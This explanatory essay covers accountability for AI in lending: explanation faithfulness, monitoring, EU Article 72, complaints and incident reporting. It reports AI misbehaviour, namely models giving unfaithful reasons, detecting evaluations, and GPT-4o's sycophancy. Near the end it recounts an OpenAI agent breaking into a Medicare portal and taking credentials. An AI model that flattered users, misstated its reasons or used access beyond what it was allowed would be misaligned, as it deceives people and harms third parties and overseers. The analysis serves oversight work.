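Before trusting the classification, the lender would also want to know whether the model often misreads irregular income. The developer may have test results on this, which it should have passed on when it explained the system. Huertas recommends that lenders' contracts require credit agencies to supply enough information to explain scores, give prompt notice of material changes to the method, and grant audit rights. A lender could ask the software firm for the same terms, and the software firm would need matching terms from the developer.

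### Whether a faithful explanation is possible

Both letters depend on somebody being able to find out why the assistant recommended refusal. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" and American law rest on the same assumption. A US lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons", and under the official interpretation these have to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved, and plausible if it sounds right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful.

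For conventional credit models, lenders can use feature attribution, which divides a score into contributions from each input. A common version uses Shapley values, from game theory. The method starts with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve and switches that person's details to the refused applicant's, one factor at a time. It records how much each switch changes the score, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes for each factor.

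Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example of an accurate but unhelpful notice. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors. If the factors are switched on one at a time, whichever of the first two comes second is credited with the whole 4, so each gets 2 when averaged over all orders. A notice that lists the top two reasons would therefore name missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would cut the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had misrecorded the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

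Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone can miss the factors behind a decision. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one makes no difference, so the ranking gives neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" leaves several choices open and that the purpose of the explanation has to guide them. For a refusal notice, they favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since that is the standard she missed.

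Attributions that add up exactly to the difference in score between an applicant and a reference applicant do not prove that the stated reason is right, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. The total is correct for the chosen reference applicant, but that applicant may be a poor choice. Grouping inputs about revolving credit may also hide whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

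The lender's assistant is a language model, so it can write its own reasons, and some loan officers already ask it to. The best recent evidence on such reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question about a case, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions.

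The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the errors available to fix:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, the error rate would fall from 20 to 14 percent, a reduction of 30 percent. The actual reductions ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the explanations were informative. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some access to its own criteria.

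In roughly 6 to 9 percent of cases for the commercial models, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and explained that it would not actively intervene, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. If 7 percent of refusal letters were misleading in the same way, a lender sending 10,000 a year would mislead 700 people. In the income task, the explanations were worse when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. That points to difficulty in describing the main factors more than to concealment of bias, though the main factors matter most to a borrower.

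Other studies are less encouraging, but they used smaller models. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether each input would raise, lower or not affect the chance of outcomes such as loan repayment, and compared the answers with Shapley-based attributions. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. The questions were about inputs in general, not a particular refusal, and the attributions are themselves imperfect. A similar study of credit classification, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), found frequent agreement, but one model described a high ratio of debt to income as bad for repayment when its attributions indicated that high ratios counted in the borrower's favour.

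*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a test that resembles the freelancer's case. Small models chose between several short profiles and named a fact that they said was missing from a rejected profile. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile did contain that fact. Rastogi then took correct complaints and added the missing fact to the profile. In one of three designs, this changed the model's choice clearly more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other two designs showed no reliable difference. So a reason such as "no evidence of regular income" may be false, and even when it is true, supplying the evidence may not change the result.

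Newer and larger models probably explain their own predictions better, up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change to an input would alter their prediction. With each doubling in model size, the proposed change worked 12 percentage points more often. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models. Developers could supply better evidence about their current models, but according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. For now, a lender should treat the assistant's stated reason as a lead to check against the file, and shouldn't paste it into a letter.

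### Accountability without a full account of the model

A regulator can ask a human loan officer what she read, what policy she applied and whether a different figure would have changed her decision, without knowing how her brain works. The lender can answer similar questions about the assistant, so the second letter could be useful even if nobody fully understands the model.

The lender first needs records. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds. Without these details, it may be impossible to establish which configuration produced the decision to refuse the freelancer. Recording them would at least let the lender prove what procedure it followed, which is much of what the CJEU requires.

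Counterfactual tests provide evidence about what caused the refusal. The software firm changes only the classification of the two payments and runs the application again. This tests the system's behaviour directly, without relying on the model's description of itself. One run is weak evidence, though. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that removing a comma can sometimes change the answer. If the system recommends refusing the original application in 19 of 20 runs and approving the corrected one in 19 of 20, the lender has a reason it can defend. If the results for the original split ten to ten, the honest explanation is that the recommendation was close to arbitrary, and the lender should reconsider the application.

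The lender must also give reasons for its policy. A test can show that income below £1,900 leads to refusal, but not that £1,900 is a sensible minimum. The lender can defend that figure with repayment data, and a regulator can assess the defence without examining the model's internal workings.

A serious objection to settling for this is that a lender could give an innocent reason that passes a counterfactual test while the model also penalises something it shouldn't. That matters because Congress wanted American refusal notices partly to discourage discrimination. Correcting the freelancer's income might win her approval even if the assistant marks down everyone from her neighbourhood, and her letter would never reveal that. Tests across thousands of applications might, so a regulator needs access to them as well as to the individual letters. Even then, it can find only the patterns it thinks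 to test for.

A lender can reduce the problem by using the model for less of the decision. The assistant could classify payments, and the lender could then apply a short published formula to accept or refuse the loan. The classification might still be wrong, but everyone could see how it affected the result. SCHUFA's reform is similar. Its new score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data, and consumers can recalculate it themselves. Someone with no recorded payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who has just resolved one gets 100. SCHUFA says the simpler score still predicts repayment accurately and cites tests by its corporate customers, which is some evidence that explainable scoring need not be much less accurate.

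Some people are puzzled by a score even when they can recalculate it themselves. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose credit ratings had fallen although their finances had not changed. According to SCHUFA's own figures, 8 percent of consumers were in a lower class under the new method. Those who complained could work out their new score, but they wanted an explanation of the change in the system.

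Many lenders are also still using the old scores. SCHUFA reported in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* that around 25 percent of companies had switched, and it expected about half to have done so by the end of 2026. Until the transition finishes at the end of 2028, a borrower may see a good new score in her SCHUFA account while a bank refuses her based on an old one. CK similarly received a reassuring score that did not match the assessment behind her refusal.

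Evidence is even harder to get when the freelancer's lender has to explain a failure, because the lender may need a model version that the developer retired months earlier or settings that the software firm overwrote. A court can order a firm to hand over trade secrets, but that power doesn't help if nobody kept the logs.

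## The duty to monitor a system in use

The logs a lender needs to explain a failure could also have helped it notice the failure sooner, if someone had been reading them. Monitoring means systematically collecting and reviewing evidence about how a system behaves in use. A lender that monitored the assistant properly would have seen refusals of self-employed applicants rise soon after the March update, before the FCA asked about them.

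Monitoring uses real cases and continues for as long as a system stays in use. Testing before release, by contrast, predicts how the system will behave, using cases that the tester has chosen. In an audit, the auditor compares the system, or the firm running it, with a standard on a particular date and gives an opinion. The auditor can also examine the monitoring, for instance by asking who read last month's alerts and what they did about them.

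Practitioners have not settled on these boundaries. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the results with a review of 87 papers. One participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and the paper leaves the question open. It defines monitoring as "any type of measurement" after deployment. That definition suits a survey of the field but would be too loose for a duty, because a firm could satisfy it by checking its system once.

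### What to watch for

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether it stays available, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Four purposes apply across these categories and need different kinds of evidence.

| Purpose | Question in the lending case | Main evidence |
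|---|---|---|
| Performance | How often does the assistant misread an applicant's income? | Staff review of a sample of outputs |
| Drift | Has the assistant become less accurate because applicants, the economy or the software have changed? | Current inputs and results, compared with those in the original test |
| Misuse | Is anyone tricking the assistant, or using it for tasks that nobody tested? | Searches for known tricks and unusual patterns of use |
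| Wider effects | Are freelancers losing access to credit generally? | Combined figures from many lenders, and outside research |

A change in the inputs does not always cause drift. If more freelancers apply and the assistant reads their statements well, its performance has not changed and there is nothing to fix. Drift is harder to spot when the inputs stay the same. After interest rates rise, a bank statement that used to indicate a safe borrower may indicate a risky one. Comparing inputs with those in the test would miss this, so somebody has to check results as well.

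People who misuse a system try not to look unusual, so a random sample is a poor way to find them. The software firm has to search for particular tricks, such as hidden text in a bank statement, and can search only for those it knows about. The model's behaviour may also mislead the people monitoring it. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. Evidence from real use helps with this, though a model that can detect a test might also detect monitoring.

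Effects that span many firms may not appear in any one firm's records. Suppose twenty lenders use assistants built on the same model, and the model undervalues irregular income. All twenty may refuse the same freelancer, while each lender's records show only one ordinary refusal.

### From a log to a decision

Monitoring starts with choosing what to measure, and the easiest figure to collect is often a poor one. The lender can count refusals on the day they happen, but the count doesn't show which refusals were correct. It takes years to find out whether approved borrowers repay, and the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have. Reviewing files by hand is a quicker way to assess accuracy, but it takes staff time.

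Participants in the NIST workshops raised two well-known problems with monitoring. One is the "streetlight effect", or looking where data is easy to get. The other is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to push it in one direction. For example, if the lender paid the software firm more when loan officers overruled the assistant less often, the firm could improve its figures by making the recommendations sound more certain.

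The firms then have to log enough to link each output to the version that produced it and to what happened next. The lender, the software firm and the developer each hold part of that record, so all three need to use the same reference number for an application.

Nobody can read every output, so reviewers take a sample. A random sample estimates the overall error rate. A targeted sample, perhaps of self-employed applicants or of cases where the loan officer disagreed, turns up more faults per hour of review but overstates how common they are. The lender needs both and should keep the results separate. Complaints can also reveal faults, though they come only from people who suspect a mistake.

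The lender should decide in advance what result will trigger an investigation, because it is tempting to explain away a bad figure after seeing it. It needs a baseline from the original test and a threshold for how far a figure can move from that baseline. A tight threshold produces false alarms, and staff may stop investigating after a few months of them. For example, if the lender tracks 20 figures each week, and chance alone would push each one past its threshold one week in 20, it will have about one false alarm a week when nothing is wrong.

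An investigation has to separate several possible causes. Refusals of self-employed people might double because the new version misreads their statements, because the lender raised its minimum income, or because an advertisement attracted riskier applicants. The software firm can narrow this down by running the same applications through the old and new versions. If the old version would have approved most of them, the update is the likely cause.

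Finally, the investigator must report the finding to someone who can act on it. This step seems weak in practice. One workshop participant complained that the plan was unclear once somebody had detected an anomaly, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" If an analyst emails a worrying chart to a shared mailbox and nobody acts on it, the refusals continue. The lender needs a named person who can suspend the assistant or demand a fix, and a deadline for that person to respond.

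### How many outputs a reviewer must read

Suppose the old version of the assistant makes a serious error in 2 percent of applications and the new version in 3 percent. A 50 percent increase in serious errors is much worse for the people affected, but it is hard to detect in a small sample. A review of 200 files from each version would be expected to find four serious errors from the old version and six from the new one. There is roughly a 30 percent chance that the new version will show no more errors than the old one.

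The standard formula for the number of files needed from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, meaning a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 3 and 2 percent:

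n = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

The lender would have to review about 3,800 outputs per version, or 7,600 altogether, which would take more than 600 hours at five minutes each. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 0.3 percent versus 0.2 percent, would take about 39,000 outputs per version. With only 200 outputs per version, the lender could reliably detect a rise from 2 percent only if the rate reached about 8 percent.

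The formula also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the errors and wrongly flag 1 percent of correct outputs, the number needed rises to about 7,300 per version. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable correct answers, or ground truth, among the barriers to monitoring. Labels from real use may arrive late, cost too much or never arrive.

The lender can review fewer files if it samples only the group it suspects. Suppose the whole increase comes from self-employed people, who make up a tenth of applicants, and their error rate has doubled from 10 to 20 percent. About 200 self-employed files from each version would be enough to detect the change. But the lender has to suspect the right group, and it learns nothing about other applicants.

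Alternatively, the software firm could run both versions on the same applications. If the assistant's output is only "approve" or "refuse" and the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. With error rates of 2 and 3 percent, the versions can disagree on at most 5 percent of applications. The firm might still have to run about 3,900 applications through both, but reviewers would read only about 200 of them. This method works only if the old version is still available, and it cannot detect drift that affects both versions equally.

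### Harms too rare for one deployer to see

Now suppose the assistant causes serious harm once in every 100,000 uses, perhaps by mixing two applicants' records and disclosing one person's finances to the other. A lender that uses it 5,000 times a year should expect one case every twenty years, and has about a 95 percent chance of seeing none in any given year.

A year with no recorded harm is therefore weak evidence of safety. Under the statistical "rule of three", zero cases in n uses gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 5,000 uses, that limit is 60 in 100,000. The lender's record is consistent with a harm up to 60 times as common as the actual one.

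A developer whose model handles 100 million such uses a year, the combined volume of 20,000 lenders of this size, should expect about 1,000 cases, or nearly three a day. In a typical year, almost 1,000 of those lenders would see a case, nearly always just one, and each might reasonably dismiss it as a one-off. Only somebody who could combine the reports would see a pattern, which is the strongest practical argument for involving the developer in monitoring after release.

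The developer still has to find the 1,000 cases among 100 million uses. A random review of 10,000 outputs would probably contain none of them. An automatic detector could search every output, but even one that caught every real case and wrongly flagged only one harmless use in 1,000 would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Reviewers would read roughly 100 harmless outputs for each harmful one. The developer would see the pattern clearly only if complaints or a much better detector brought the cases together.

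### The Epic sepsis model

The problems of measures, thresholds and false alarms all appeared in a model that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), researchers have linked each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in deaths. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

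In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

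According to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026), the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases at the alert threshold in the Michigan test, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct. MedCity News (2021) reported that it raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients. These figures imply that, in 100 typical stays, about seven patients had sepsis and nearly 20 triggered alerts. Only about two of those who triggered alerts had sepsis, so the model missed about five cases.

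The two sets of figures differed partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better. That is true, but the model would then have caught fewer than the 33 percent of cases it was already catching.

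The 2026 meta-analysis combined studies of 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65, which shows that the 2021 result was not peculiar to one hospital. But performance varied widely between places. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not tell from the developer's average or Michigan's result how well the model worked on its own patients.

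Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and let hospitals adjust it using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

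Even so, at thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The required score ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or overwhelmed its staff with alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the model locally and silence repeated alerts.

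The Michigan team's test was a one-off study, closer to an audit than to monitoring, and it appeared three years after the model's release. Routine checks by hospitals could have found the problem earlier, but better detection alone would not have been enough. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after unfavourable results were public, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

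### What Article 72 adds to the principles

The British and Japanese principles and the G7 code all cover systems in use, but none of them requires a firm to produce a monitoring plan that an authority can inspect. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires one for high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the current text.

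Under Article 72, the provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" about the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and it must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system continues to comply with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation, to which the authorities have full access. The Act defines the purpose of post-market monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

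If the lending case took place in the EU, the software firm would normally be the provider of the high-risk system, because it sells the credit assistant under its own name. The developer of the underlying model would not owe this duty, although only the developer sees enough use to detect rare harms.

Article 72 sets no sample size, frequency or threshold for monitoring, which only has to be "proportionate" to the technology and the risks. The European Commission was due to add some detail by February 2026 through a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the July 2026 amendments removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The legislators say in the preamble on EUR-Lex that this gives providers more flexibility to tailor monitoring to their organisation. Providers are therefore bound by a rule to have a plan, but only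 by a principle on the quality of their monitoring.

The duty's start date is also unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The amended Act does not expressly postpone Article 72. But it delays the classification of systems as high-risk along with the high-risk requirements, so Article 72 will probably have little practical effect on credit systems before December 2027.

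A regulator under either kind of regime could make a vague monitoring duty easier to check by asking each firm for the smallest deterioration its sample would reliably detect. A software firm that reviews 200 files per version would have to report that its error rate could rise from 2 percent to nearly 8 percent before it was likely to notice. The regulator could then judge whether that level of detection was proportionate for credit decisions, without prescribing one sample size for every system.

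### Who finds the failures that become public

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of monitoring in AI failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and narrowed them to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, partly by excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation and scams. Internal monitoring revealed only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 percent. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases. The study found no evidence of the kind of monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1 percent of incidents.

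They classed 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, but only 5.3 percent of the others. They call internal monitoring a strong indicator of better compliance and suggest that it may directly improve compliance.

The result of this comparison is partly built into the method. Incidents were coded for Article 72 using both how they were detected and keywords about monitoring, so an incident that a firm found through its own monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. This overlap would tend to produce a link between monitoring and detection by the firm. The paper's statistical test shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it cannot remove the overlap.

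Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 95.8 percent of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment with NIST's voluntary risk management framework, compared with 58.1 percent of the others. That measure covers responses, communication and withdrawal as well as monitoring, so it overlaps less with the method of detection. This gap is much smaller and still rests on 24 cases.

The 77.1 percent figure needs similar care. It comes from automated coding that searched public reports for relevant words. Newspaper articles about harmful chatbots seldom describe the company's monitoring, so some of these firms may have monitored their systems without any reporter mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues recommend checking the coding against the judgement of legal experts, which nobody has yet done. The figure also does not measure how often firms broke the law, because the incidents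 happened before Article 72 applied and many involved systems or countries outside its scope.

They acknowledge that a public database probably leaves out many incidents that firms find and fix privately. The 5 percent therefore cannot be the share of all AI failures that firms detect themselves. It is still reasonable evidence that when an AI failure becomes public, someone outside the firm has usually exposed it. A regulator that relied only on firms' own monitoring would miss an important source of information about failures.

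### Monitoring and privacy

A reviewer may need to read the freelancer's bank statements to check whether the assistant misread her income. These show where she lives and shops, and perhaps that she pays a therapist or a trade union. If the developer kept every input from every lender, it would hold millions of such records on people who have never heard of it. A thief or a curious employee could do a lot of harm with them, and data protection law requires firms to use no more personal data than they need.

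Contracts also make monitoring harder, because business customers often buy access to a model on the condition that the developer does not keep their inputs and outputs. A bank may have good reasons to insist on this, including its own duties of confidentiality. Rao and colleagues cite research that such commitments may block information sharing, and that firms cannot legally share some activity logs without consent. If the developer can examine only conversations with ordinary consumers, its 100 million uses are much less informative. A fault that appears only when the model reads bank statements could affect thousands of applicants without leaving any trace in the developer's data.

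A developer can monitor use through aggregate statistics. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, produces summaries of how people use its models in place of individual conversations. A developer could learn this way that lenders had started using its model to write reasons for refusal, without reading anyone's letter. Aggregates are good for finding common uses and gradual changes but poor for finding rare harms, because the details that would identify a harm may also identify a person. If a tool suppressed every category with fewer than 500 conversations, a fault that appeared in 50 would not appear in the summary. The Clio paper describes a trade-off between privacy and granularity, and says the tool cannot definitively establish what a user intended.

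The other reply is to monitor inside the deployer's organisation. The lender already holds the bank statements lawfully, so its staff can review them and send the developer only a count, such as "14 misread incomes in 600 self-employed files, version 3.2". This protects privacy better than central storage, but it makes rare harms harder to detect. A lender with 5,000 uses a year will hardly ever see a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, and may not recognise it when it appears.

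The two replies work better together. The developer could define the fault precisely and supply a detector that runs on each lender's computers and returns only totals. If 20,000 lenders did this, the developer could see the pattern of 1,000 cases without receiving any bank statements. This would require a common definition, contracts that permit the reporting and enough staff at each lender to check what the detector flags. The detector would also find only faults that somebody had thought to define. For an unfamiliar fault, an engineer would probably need to see a few actual cases, with the applicants' consent or with their names removed.

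The privacy objection is therefore a strong argument against developers keeping everything, but a fairly weak one against monitoring itself. Deletion also does not always serve the person whose data is held. The freelancer has an interest in the lender not circulating her bank statements, but also in somebody discovering that the assistant misread them. If the software firm deletes all its records after 30 days and she complains after 60, the deletion has protected her data but also destroyed the proof of the mistake. The firm could delete its copies of the statements quickly and keep the model version, the classification of each payment and the recommendation for longer, under a reference number that only the lender can connect to her name.

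## User feedback, complaints and incident reports

A freelancer who complains that the assistant misread her income gives the lender evidence its own monitoring may have missed. She also wants a reply and still hopes to get the loan. If the lender only forwards her message to a product team as feedback, the software firm might fix the fault within a month without anyone replying to her.

### Three channels

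Feedback is information that a firm uses to improve a product. A loan officer who clicks a thumbs-down beside a poor summary has given feedback, and nobody owes the officer a reply. A person who makes a complaint is entitled to an answer, and to a remedy if she is right. An incident report goes to a regulator or another third party so that they can protect themselves, investigate or warn others. The firm responsible for a system receives feedback and complaints, but usually has to send incident reports.

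Clicks on a rating button are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because an officer who gives a poor rating may have disliked the recommendation, the wording or the wait. The software firm can learn more if it stores each rating with the output and the version of the assistant, invites the officer to add a reason, and has somebody read the reasons. Even then, it hears only from users. Loan officers may like a short, confident summary that leaves out two of the freelancer's payments, and the freelancer has no way to rate it.

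To complain, she needs a contact point she can find, a person who must respond by a deadline and can change the decision, and somewhere to appeal if the response is poor. British lending already has most of this. Under the FCA's rules, a lender normally has eight weeks to send a final response. She can then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and whose decision binds the lender if she accepts it. Since June 2026, data protection law has also required organisations to give people a way to complain about the use of their data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. In practice she would complain to the lender, because the developer doesn't know who she is.

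A firm can resolve a complaint without learning from it. Suppose a freelancer complains that a lender's AI assistant misread her income, and the lender reviews her invoices, approves the loan and closes the case. The assistant will misread the next freelancer's income too, and most applicants won't complain. The complaints team therefore has to record the cause and pass it to whoever monitors the assistant, who could, for example, open an investigation after the third complaint about misread income in a month.

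Complaint numbers are a poor measure of how well a system works. Complaints to Australia's privacy regulator rose 60 percent in a year, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. New transparency duties for automated decisions start on 10 December 2026 and will probably bring more complaints, some from people who had just as much reason to complain before but didn't know a computer program was involved. A lender that explains its refusals properly may likewise get more complaints than one that sends vague letters, and a regulator that ranked the two by complaints would penalise the better one.

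Incident reporting needs a definition of what the firm must report, a deadline, and a recipient who will read the report promptly and can act on it. The report must also make clear whether harm has already happened or only could happen. Much went wrong for OpenAI and the Australian government in September 2026 because these things were missing. An earlier OpenAI episode shows that a firm can also mishandle user feedback even when it receives a great deal of it.

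### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which then ran mainly on the GPT-4o model. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's own description, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

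Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison criticised this explanation as "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

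In that longer account, OpenAI describes how it adjusts a model through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and incorporated fresher data.

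Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A small calculation with invented figures shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total score is:

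(1 − w) × main signal + w × users' ratings

When w, the weight on user ratings, is 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66. At 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68. It overtakes the frank answer when w passes one third, and a team that raised the weight gradually might see nothing wrong until then. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot check how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI is less sure about the effect of memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but perhaps not in general.

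OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was checking whether users approved of a model it had trained partly to earn people's approval.

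The update had good test results, but some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

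Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

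Feedback had rewarded the fault that OpenAI would have wanted it to reveal. This can happen whenever a fault pleases the person giving the rating. Loan officers' ratings could likewise reward false certainty in the lender's assistant, because a recommendation that sounds certain makes an officer's job easier whether or not it is right. If the software firm trained the assistant on those ratings, officers would become more satisfied as the summaries got worse, and any trial that measured satisfaction would record an improvement.

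Firms should not ignore users, whose feedback helped expose the fault that weekend, but they should keep some evidence out of training, such as complaints or reviews by experts who score answers against a written standard. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which seems less likely to help, because someone whom a chatbot has flattered for six months may be very satisfied with it.

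The longer account explains the failure well, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it within eight days of completing the rollout. But the company chose what to cover, and no regulator could require it to disclose the weights, the number of trial users or what the uneasy testers wrote.

### The Medicare portal incident

Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery. In June 2026, another OpenAI model caused an incident that the affected organisation did not notice, so the organisation depended on OpenAI to report it.

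OpenAI gave an experimental agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them, and it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for national health insurance. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that the agent ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

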